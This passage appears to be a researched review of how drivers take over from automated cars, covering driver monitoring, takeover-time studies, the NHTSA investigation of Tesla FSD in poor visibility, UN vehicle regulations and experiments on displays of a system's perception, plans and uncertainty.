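*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers are safest when they do nothing but watch, using 38 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself, the drivers had nothing else to do, held a conversation or did a demanding memory task. A voice then asked them to take over because of a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle ahead.

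The researchers expected the extra tasks to increase the drivers' workload, but drivers rated it lower. In the pedestrian scenario, they rated mental demand at 3.9 after only monitoring and 2.7 after doing the memory task. Their effort ratings were 3.5 and 2.2. Monitoring alone therefore seems to be a demanding task, so it is not a neutral baseline for measuring a driver's readiness.

The extra tasks made no clear difference to how long drivers took to complete the takeover, but this does not show that distraction is harmless. Azimi and colleagues started timing only when a driver first touched the controls, so the result leaves out any delay in reacting. The voice also told drivers when to act, which a Level 2 car may not do. And the memory task was auditory, so unlike a phone, it left their eyes free.

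Some drivers appear to have fallen asleep. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and the police have not released the car's model or software version. If the driver's account is correct, the car failed to respond to the closure, and its attention monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time.

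A month earlier, a US congressman had asked the Department of Transportation to act on the problem. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot show how common this is, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed. Some of the videos could be staged, and those filmed from outside the car may not show which system was on. The rise in 2026 could also be due to more people using FSD or more people filming.

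### Cameras that watch the driver

The main remedy is a driver monitoring system. Older versions detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, usually by sensing small turning forces. Newer ones track the driver's head, eyelids and gaze with a camera, often using infrared light to work in the dark. If the driver looks away for too long or closes their eyes, the car warns them, more insistently if they do not respond, and may finally slow down or refuse to let them use the automation again.

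European Union rules, for example, require new cars travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, that warning would have come 2.5 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an operator had to brake fully by about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, so Vasquez would have had about half a second to react. Earlier warnings might have helped more. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. Uber later installed a camera that warns the operator after several seconds of looking away and also sends a report to a supervisor, who can address the habit before it causes a crash.

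Trials suggest that cameras that watch the driver work better than steering-wheel sensors, but that drivers adapt to either. In tests published by the US motoring organisation AAA in 2022, cars with cameras warned distracted drivers sooner and more persistently than cars that only sensed the steering wheel, though testers could fool both types. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, followed 14 people in 2024 as they drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot's steering-wheel reminders. Warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond fell by 64 per cent after the first week, partly because drivers learned to touch the wheel in time and then go back to what they were doing. A manufacturer that counted only the warnings would have mistaken this fall for an improvement in attention.

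Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main driver monitor since 2024. Its manual says this monitoring does not activate when something covers the camera, when the light is poor, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia. The driver was wearing large sunglasses and had two children in the car. Digital Trends also mentions reports of owners fooling the camera with plastic dolls' heads.

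In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to add more prominent warnings and other checks to Autopilot. Four months later, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had them.

According to the release notes for FSD version 15, driver monitoring now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should close one of the gaps. It is also less strict in "higher speed driver profiles", settings that make the car drive faster. The notes don't specify how much longer a driver in those profiles may look away. Fewer unnecessary warnings might make drivers less inclined to defeat the camera, but the looser monitoring applies to the cars that travel farthest during each glance away from the road. At 30 metres a second, a car travels another 60 metres if the driver looks away for two more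 seconds. If the new version also makes critical mistakes 25 times rarer, as Tesla claims, drivers in those profiles will have less reason to watch the road while also being monitored less strictly.

Even a perfect camera can detect only where drivers are looking, not whether they understand what they see. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then approached a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag without slowing, and 21 drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. Many of the drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

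A gaze monitor would have rated those 21 drivers as attentive. They saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted how the car would respond, a mistake that a display of the car's planned path might correct.

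## How much time a driver needs to take over and how much warning the system gives

At motorway speed, a driver who first sees an obstacle 100 metres ahead must start braking within about 1.2 seconds to stop in time. In experiments, drivers take more than twice that long on average to start braking or steering, even though a signal tells them when to act. A car can give its driver more time by warning early, but only if it detects that something is wrong.

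### The steps of a takeover

A takeover is the return of control from the system to a person. When the system asks for it, several things have to happen in order:

1. The system detects a problem, such as glare in a camera or the end of the area where it can drive.
2. It warns the driver.
3. The driver looks up.
4. The driver works out what is happening on the road.
5. The driver decides whether to brake, steer or do both.
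6. The driver starts to do it.
7. The driver brings the car under stable control.

If the system has simply missed a cyclist, the first two steps never happen.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent. Takeover time therefore covers steps 3 to 6. Other researchers end the interval earlier, for instance when the driver's hands return to the wheel, so results from different studies are not always comparable.

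### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest pooled analysis, covers 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times it collected average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The situation explains part of this range. The table shows results from two of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list. The first four rows come from one experiment and the last two from the other.

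| Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Younger, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Younger, on the phone, light traffic | 2.76 s | 0.88 s |
| Younger, on the phone, heavy traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
| Younger, reading, no urgency | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Older, reading, no urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

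Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds to takeover time, while a phone conversation added less than 0.2. Across all their studies, Zhang and colleagues found shorter times when the situation was urgent, when drivers were neither holding a device nor looking at something else, and when the request included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

An average is a poor basis for deciding how early to warn people, because the slowest drivers are the ones most likely to crash. For the older readers in the table, two standard deviations above the mean is 8.0 seconds. Takeover times are skewed toward the slow end, so a few drivers in a hundred may well need longer than that. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis used means, so individual participants could have taken much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses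 Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that individual times in one well-known experiment ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Many of those drivers were probably in no hurry, so the upper figure does not mean that anyone would need 25 seconds in an emergency.

Takeover times on real roads can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. The drivers were probably this fast because most of them were test operators who were already watching the road.

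Ordinary owners may take over more slowly than participants in experiments, who know that a request is coming. In the driving-simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster if they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but the owner of a reliable car may not have had to take over for months.

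### A quick reaction is not yet a good manoeuvre

Drivers get their hands and feet into position in about the same time whatever the situation, possibly because this is largely a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer and varies more, so a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know which way to steer.

The time budget is the time between the first warning, or the first visible sign of trouble, and the moment a crash can no longer be avoided. Experimenters usually measure it to the moment the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed instead. By their measure, the most common budget for distracted drivers is 7 seconds. At 30 metres a second, that puts the obstacle 210 metres away. Stopping takes about 64 metres of hard braking, so the driver has 4.9 seconds to start braking.

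Drivers given less warning react sooner but drive worse, often because they overreact. In one experiment, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds of warning and 2.98 seconds when they had 7. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of a late warning. Even 7 seconds may be too short, since one of the earliest studies to test that warning time found that drivers still had low situation awareness.

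Liang and colleagues used ten studies that recommended a time budget to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further 6 seconds for drivers to carry out the manoeuvre. The studies used different criteria for success, so the total of 8.65 seconds is only a rough guide. Liang and colleagues also warn against requesting a takeover too early, because drivers may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin, although such predictions are still at an early stage.

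### The last 100 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and an obstacle becomes visible 100 metres ahead. The driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

- Stopping distance = 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 m
- Distance left for everything before braking = 100 − 64 = 36 m
- Time left = 36 / 30 = 1.2 s

The table shows what happens with different delays, assuming that the brakes work at full force as soon as the driver presses the pedal.

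| Delay before braking | Distance left to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (average in manufacturers' road data) | 66 m | Stops about 1.5 m short |
| 2 s | 40 m | Hits the obstacle at 66 km/h |
| 2.72 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 18 m | Hits it at 91 km/h |
| 3.52 s (younger drivers in heavy traffic) | None | Hits it at 108 km/h |

With the average delay of 2.72 seconds, the driver would have to see the obstacle from 146 metres away to stop in time.

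Steering can take less distance than braking. If the car accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it moves 2 metres to one side in one second, while travelling 30 metres forward. That leaves about 2.3 seconds for the earlier steps, ignoring the time the car takes to respond to the wheel. But the driver also has to check that the next lane is clear, which takes time.

A car that had detected the obstacle at 100 metres would normally brake by itself instead of asking a person to do it. An emergency this short therefore arises mainly when the system has missed or misjudged the obstacle, and then it usually gives no warning.

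### Which displays a driver can read in time

A driver can respond to an alarm in 1.2 seconds but can't study a picture in that time. The table roughly classifies the displays by what each requires of the driver.

| Display | What the driver has to do | When it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration | Notice it and look at the road | In the last second, if it comes at once |
| One large symbol near the line of sight | Recognise it | Possibly in the last second |
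| Planned path | Compare it with the road ahead | Mostly beforehand |
| Animated view of the street | Find an object and check it against the road | Beforehand |
| Uncertainty bar | Notice a change and decide what it means | Beforehand |
| Written reason | Read a sentence | Beforehand |

NVIDIA's example of a written reason, about nudging left past a stopped truck, has 11 words. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a driver takes 2.75 seconds to read it, and the car travels more than 80 metres in that time. The display itself can also lag. By one estimate, Tesla's Reality View is about a second behind the road, so most of the 1.2 seconds would be gone before the driver looked at it.

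A display can make much more difference if the driver reads it beforehand. If the driver slows from 30 to 20 metres a second after reading a message about poor visibility, the stopping distance falls from 64 to 29 metres. The driver then has 3.6 seconds to react to an obstacle 100 metres ahead, three times as long as at the higher speed.

A display of the planned path can also reveal a mistake before the car's motion does. Suppose the obstacle is visible from 200 metres and the car normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so it would start braking 150 metres away. A driver who watches only the car's motion cannot tell until then that it has failed to detect the obstacle, and has 2.9 seconds left to start braking hard. If the display shows at 200 metres that the planned path doesn't include a stop, the driver has 4.5 seconds.

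That advantage disappears when visibility is poor. At 100 metres, a car that had detected the obstacle would already be braking hard, so the first sign of trouble is that it isn't slowing down. Fog and glare make errors more likely and also leave less time for a display to reveal them.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras alone, it added degradation detection, software that is supposed to alert the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes that happened in poor visibility with FSD on.

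The first stage, PE24031, began with four crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes to conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA initially asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, then narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the investigation included nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

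NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary of the first stage, reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The drivers therefore had little or no warning when the environment model was missing the vehicle ahead.

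Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and it suggests the update would have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and its concerns included the updated version. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents. The count of nine crashes may be too low because of limits in Tesla's data.

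In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter notes that the drivers may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that it was up to them to prevent a crash. Several requests concern the steps of a takeover and what the driver could see:

- How long FSD takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.
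- How many visibility alerts each driver received, of what type, and how long before the crash the last one came.
- Recreations of what the car's screen would have shown immediately before and during each crash, along with drawings of the planned path and the relevant road users.
- Why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime.

The recreations could help show whether the display gave drivers a usable clue. If the vehicle ahead vanished from the screen several seconds before impact, an attentive driver had some chance of noticing even without an alert. If the screen showed the vehicle normally until impact, the display may have falsely reassured the driver. Even a correct clue would have been hard to use in thick fog, but in glare a driver might see better than the cameras, for example by lowering the sun visor.

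The change to the alert matters because a silent warning works only if the driver is looking at the screen. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, adding a sound to a visual warning shortened the mean takeover time by about 0.45 seconds, or 13 metres at 30 metres a second. Those participants were expecting a warning, and a driver who isn't could miss a silent one. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes had caused the software to miss more real problems.

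Other requests concern what drivers believe about the system. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has. One was a post in which Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

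Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for the screen recreations. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends.

### Why a system may not know that it needs help

A system can warn only about problems it detects. Some are easy to detect, such as a camera that stops sending images or the approaching end of a mapped area. Others leave no obvious sign. For example, if low sun makes a pale lorry blend into the sky, the software may report an empty road with high confidence. A check for degraded vision that uses the same images can fail for the same reason.

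Making the check more sensitive catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a car's cameras become dangerously impaired once every 10,000 kilometres, and the software catches 90 per cent of these cases but also gives a false alarm every 500 kilometres. Over 10,000 kilometres the driver gets 20 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only about one alert in 23 is genuine. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to two but catch only 60 per cent of the real cases. Nearly one alert in four would then be genuine, but the driver would get no warning in 40 per cent of the dangerous cases.

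If warnings usually work, drivers may learn to treat no warning as a sign that all is well. A display of detected objects could still reveal that the system has missed a lorry, because it doesn't depend on the system recognising its own failure. But it helps only if the driver looks at the screen before there is an emergency.

### What United Nations rules require

Countries including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union apply common technical rules for vehicles under a 1958 United Nations agreement. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so NHTSA's investigation of Tesla rests on US safety-defect law. Two of the UN rules take opposite approaches to warnings because they differ on whether the driver or the system must watch the road.

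| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | Driver control assistance (Level 2) |
| Who watches the road | The system | The driver |
| When the system must alert the driver to its limits | As soon as it detects an unplanned problem, or early enough to stop before a planned one | When it detects that it has reached a limit |
| Time for the driver to respond | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre | No fixed minimum |
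| If a collision is imminent | The system must brake or steer | The driver remains responsible for avoiding it |

Under Regulation 157, the request to take over must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver has not responded after 10 seconds, the car slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres a second, it travels 300 metres in those 10 seconds and another 113 while braking at that limit. The request for a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, therefore has to come more than 400 metres ahead. The system can do this with a map, but not when an obstacle appears at 100 metres, which is why the regulation leaves such emergencies to the system. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

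A ten-second warning is longer than the 8.65 seconds that Liang and colleagues' figures suggest, and far longer than most drivers in experiments take to respond. But it helps only if the system detects the problem. Regulation 157 requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down.

Regulation 171 requires the car to warn a driver who looks away for more than a few seconds, and eventually to stop if the driver doesn't respond. It does more to keep drivers ready to take over than to guarantee them time to do so. If the software doesn't detect that fog has impaired its cameras, the driver may still be looking at the road but gets no alert about the fog.

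A third regulation will cover automated driving systems more broadly, including those in fully driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It centers on a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer must show with evidence that its system is acceptably safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, late amendments changed the requirements for fallback, or what happens when the system can't continue.

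The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

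## What experiments find when people are shown the system's perception, plans and uncertainty

In experiments, displays of the system's reasoning often make people feel more aware of the traffic, and some raise trust. Far fewer experiments test whether a display helps a driver take over, partly because most participants watch a video and have no car to control.

Improving a driver's trust, situation awareness or takeover performance does not necessarily improve the other two, though researchers often discuss them together as if it did. A driver may trust a car more without knowing more about the road, and a driver who does know more may still brake too late.

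### How researchers measure each outcome

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the system". A high score is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify that trust.

Situation awareness has two common measures. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves. They report how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood what was happening. The score is:

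- awareness = understanding + supply − demand

Someone who rates understanding at 14, supply at 17 and demand at 13 scores 18. If a display makes the same scene feel less demanding and they lower their demand rating to 11, the score rises to 20, even if they have noticed nothing new.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a test in which researchers freeze the video or simulation and ask questions that have right answers, such as which road user was in front of the car.

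Takeover performance covers how quickly drivers respond, how hard they steer and brake, and how close they come to a collision. Measuring it takes a simulator or a real car, so it costs much more than giving drivers a questionnaire.

### Highlighting what the system detects

*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested displays that colour pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and road signs. In the first online study, 32 people each watched five 50-second videos of a simulated city drive. One video had no display, two showed the colours on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, and two showed them directly over the objects, as if the whole windscreen were a transparent screen. In each pair, one version coloured only moving objects and the other also coloured signs.

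| Average rating | No display | Tablet, with signs | Windscreen, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness | 16.25 | 16.94 | 19.56 |
| Trust | 4.29 | 4.65 | 5.17 |

The windscreen version scored significantly higher than no display on awareness, but the difference in trust narrowly missed significance. It also scored higher than the tablet on both measures. The tablet, which resembles the centre screens of current cars, raised awareness by less than a point. Displays covering the whole windscreen were still only planned. The Volkswagen head-up display that Colley and colleagues give as an example measured about 22 by 9 centimetres.

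For a second study, the researchers filmed a real drive through the German city of Ulm and used a neural network to colour the objects. The 41 participants watched the drive with and without the windscreen colours, for 3 minutes and 37 seconds each time. With the colours, self-rated awareness rose from 16.61 to 21.02, and mental effort did not change significantly. Trust barely changed, from 3.31 to 3.32.

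Trust may have stayed flat because the network made visible mistakes. The simulation had coloured every object perfectly, whereas the real network's colours flickered. One participant wrote that the display showed how poor the recognition still was, and that they had trusted the system more without it. Others may have found the display reassuring, and gains and losses in trust could have cancelled out in the average. The study could not show whether trust had become more appropriate, because its questions were about the car in general and not about the objects the network got wrong.

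A participant in the first study described a different effect, feeling safer and more in control with the display but having been "alert at every encounter" without it. One comment is weak evidence, but a critic of displays would fear this effect, in which people rely on the display instead of staying alert.

The style of the display may matter less than having one at all. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (2021), Colley, Krauß and colleagues compared four displays in virtual reality, using overlays on the scene, a head-up display or bands of light. All four raised trust, perceived safety and acceptance compared with no display, but their effects hardly differed. With only 20 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, people may respond more to the presence of a display than to its content.

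### Predictions and the planned path

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people in the United States a filmed drive through Ulm. They divided them into eight groups to test every combination of three layers of information: coloured objects, predictions for other road users and the car's own planned path. One group saw none of these layers. The predictions were circles above pedestrians, whose colour indicated whether the pedestrian was likely to cross, and arrows for the paths of vehicles.

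In the 2022 experiment, showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale. People who saw the path also gave the car lower ratings for predicting what pedestrians and vehicles would do, which is consistent with the fall in trust. The 2026 study of optimised displays, by some of the same researchers, cites this experiment as evidence that showing the planned path raises trust, which is the opposite of what the experiment found.

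Predictions for other road users made watching harder and lowered people's opinion of the car.

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many visualisations (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| The car recognises all pedestrians perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognises all vehicles perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |

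People who saw the system's predictions rated it lower, and their ratings may have been more accurate. No current system recognises pedestrians perfectly in every situation, yet people who saw no predictions came fairly close to agreeing that this one did. Colley and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that people trust automated vehicles too much. However, they did not compare the ratings with the software's performance, so the lower ratings could also be a reaction to a cluttered picture.

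Overall self-rated awareness did not differ between the eight groups in 2022, whereas very similar coloured objects had raised it by more than four points in 2021. One likely reason is that the 2021 participants saw the drive both with and without colours, so they could compare the two and may have guessed which one the researchers hoped would do better. Each 2022 participant saw only one version. Coloured objects did raise the understanding part of the score in 2022, but only when the screen also showed the planned path. A path may be easier to understand when the viewer can see what the car is steering around.

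In this experiment, a network estimated the pedestrians' intentions, but the researchers drew the other vehicles' paths and the car's own planned path by hand in video-editing software, over footage from a phone on the passenger side. The study therefore measured how people react to a path that always matches what the car does next, and could not test whether a displayed path helps them spot a planning mistake.

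### Showing uncertainty

Two 2013 experiments on showing uncertainty, both summarised by Colley and colleagues (2021), seem to contradict each other about trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a simple human-like symbol when the system reached its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision and had higher awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues displayed bars showing how well the system could drive. Drivers who saw the bars also took over sooner, but trusted the automation less.

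Both results could come from displays that work. Suppose the system struggles on 10 of 100 stretches of road. A good uncertainty display might lead drivers to trust it at 95 out of 100 on the 90 easy stretches and at 20 on the 10 hard ones:

- average trust = (90 × 95 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 87.5

After getting the display, a driver who had trusted the car at 80 everywhere trusts it more on average, while one who had trusted it at 95 everywhere trusts it less, although both now rely on it in the same way and more appropriately than before. Experimenters cannot detect this improvement from a single trust score at the end of a drive, so they would have to ask about trust separately on the easy and hard stretches.

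The designs may also have contributed, because a symbol that appears only at the system's limits implies that everything is fine the rest of the time, while constantly visible bars remind the driver that the system has limits.

The earlier takeovers are the more useful finding because they are a measure of what drivers did. But they don't show that understanding the system's uncertainty helped drivers. A symbol that appears when the system reaches a limit is also an early warning, and a plain beep at the same moment might have worked as well. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would need a group that got only the beep.

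Kunze and colleagues looked for ways to display uncertainty that draw less attention away from the road. In one study, they had people sort different visual styles and found that hue conveyed urgency especially well. In another, they argued that reading uncertainty from the instrument panel can increase workload, so they added a strip of light at the edge of the driver's vision and a vibrating seat, which let drivers pay more attention to the road. However, like other abstract displays, a strip of light does not show what the system is unsure about.

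### Giving reasons

In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested messages about a car that braked by itself to avoid an obstacle. A "how" message described the action, such as braking, and a "why" message gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reports that drivers who got both messages drove most safely but also had the highest workload. Drivers who got only the "how" message drove worse and tried to take back control without understanding why the car had acted.

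This is one of the few results about driving rather than opinion, and it suggests that an incomplete explanation can do harm. It may also help explain the lower trust in the 2022 video study, since a planned path shown alone is a kind of "how" message. The comparison is loose because Koo's drivers were reacting to a sudden stop, while the video's viewers had nothing to do. The "why" message was also true, so drivers were right to agree with the car, but a supervising driver also needs reasons that help them disagree when the car is wrong.

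Avetisyan and colleagues cite two studies in which explaining an action beforehand raised trust more than explaining it afterward. In a third study, Körber and colleagues (2018) explained takeover requests only after the takeover, which improved people's understanding without lowering their trust. Although it comes too late to help with that takeover, such an explanation could prepare a driver for the next one.

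Avetisyan and colleagues tested explanations written to match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They recruited 340 people online, who watched six videos of 30 to 45 seconds each. Some read the explanations, others read and heard them, and a control group got none. In one video, the car stops abruptly and a pedestrian then crosses the street. The perception version of the explanation was "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension version added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the anticipation version added a 90 per cent risk of hitting the pedestrian.

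Every version raised awareness on the SAGAT questions, and the version people received accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. SAGAT scores are stronger evidence than self-ratings. Awareness rose slightly more when people heard the text as well as read it. But the two extra levels of explanation in the longer versions brought no measurable gain over "Running pedestrian detected".

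Part of the gain may come from reading the answers off the screen. In the training video, one question was which road user was in front of the car, and the right answer was a pedestrian. Someone who had just read a message about a pedestrian could answer correctly without having seen the pedestrian on the road. To rule this out, researchers could ask about things the explanation does not mention, such as a cyclist on the other side of the street. Those questions would also show whether the text had drawn attention away from the rest of the scene.

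Trust followed a different pattern from awareness. Only the comprehension version raised trust above the control group's level, and it also produced the highest workload. Participants trusted the anticipation version less, although it contained more information, perhaps because the additional text was redundant or because a message about a 90 per cent risk of hitting someone is alarming.

Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, found a clearer difference between effects on trust and on awareness. They gave drivers who were busy with another task no information, a little or a fuller amount. Both amounts raised trust, but only the fuller amount raised self-rated awareness, mostly because drivers felt they understood the situation better. The smaller amount did not improve their comprehension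 of obstacles on the road.

Drivers with the fuller information also behaved more trustingly, judging by how they divided their attention between monitoring and the other task. This is a benefit for a fallback-ready user, who may look away, but it could be dangerous for a supervising driver, even though it came with higher awareness.

### Displays that adapt to people's ratings

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but a 2026 study of optimised displays by Colley, Jansen and colleagues ran online for three days, with 74 participants in the United States. On the first day, most of them received a display designed by an algorithm, by a group of experts or by themselves. The algorithm then kept adjusting the display for some participants, while the design stayed fixed for others.

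In the group with continued adjustment, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and mental load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. People with a frozen design found the display less useful and attractive over time. Some of the improvements occurred almost entirely between the first and second days, so Colley and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to novelty and repeated exposure.

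The comparison mainly tests whether adjusting a display beats leaving it alone. It provides little evidence on whether having a display beats having none, because the group without one had no counterpart with continued adjustment. If daily adjustment caused the gap in trust between the adjusted and frozen groups, that gap should have widened from day to day, but it did not widen significantly.

Trust rose because the display had changed to suit the viewer, even though the simulated car drove no better on the third day than on the first. An algorithm that adjusts a display to get higher trust ratings will select whatever raises trust, whether or not the car's driving justifies it. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures are subjective, and that the new designs could affect how closely people monitor the car. An algorithm could instead adjust the display to increase the share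 of the system's errors that people catch, but this would require a simulator that produces errors.

### Whether awareness leads to better takeovers

Advocates of displays usually assume that drivers with better situation awareness will take over better. Earlier research supports this to some extent, since drivers with higher awareness tended to complete takeovers more safely. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined which aspects of a takeover are associated with awareness and which with spare capacity, meaning a driver's capability minus the demands of the task.

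In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over from an automated car nine times on a motorway with a crash ahead. The car beeped and displayed a text alert seven seconds before it would have reached the crash. Traffic ranged from none to heavy, and the drivers did an easier or harder memory task while the car drove. After each takeover, they rated their awareness, their capability and the demands of the situation. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

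The researchers analysed 466 takeovers. They first trained a model to predict each aspect of performance from the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. Then they added the measures of awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the model's typical error shrank. A larger reduction means the added information is more closely related to performance.

| What the model predicts | Error reduction from adding awareness | Error reduction from adding spare capacity |
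|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to first conscious steering or pedal input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Sharpest steering | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |
| Shortest time to collision | None | 3.0% (not significant) |

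Drivers with greater awareness, who had been more alert and had looked at the road more often, had faster first reactions. They pressed the button and looked up sooner. Drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Once the model included spare capacity, adding awareness did not significantly improve its predictions of how the driver handled the car.

Neither measure helped predict how close the driver came to a collision, which is the most direct measure of safety in the table. So awareness seems to help a driver start a takeover, but this experiment offers little evidence that it makes the rest of the takeover safer.

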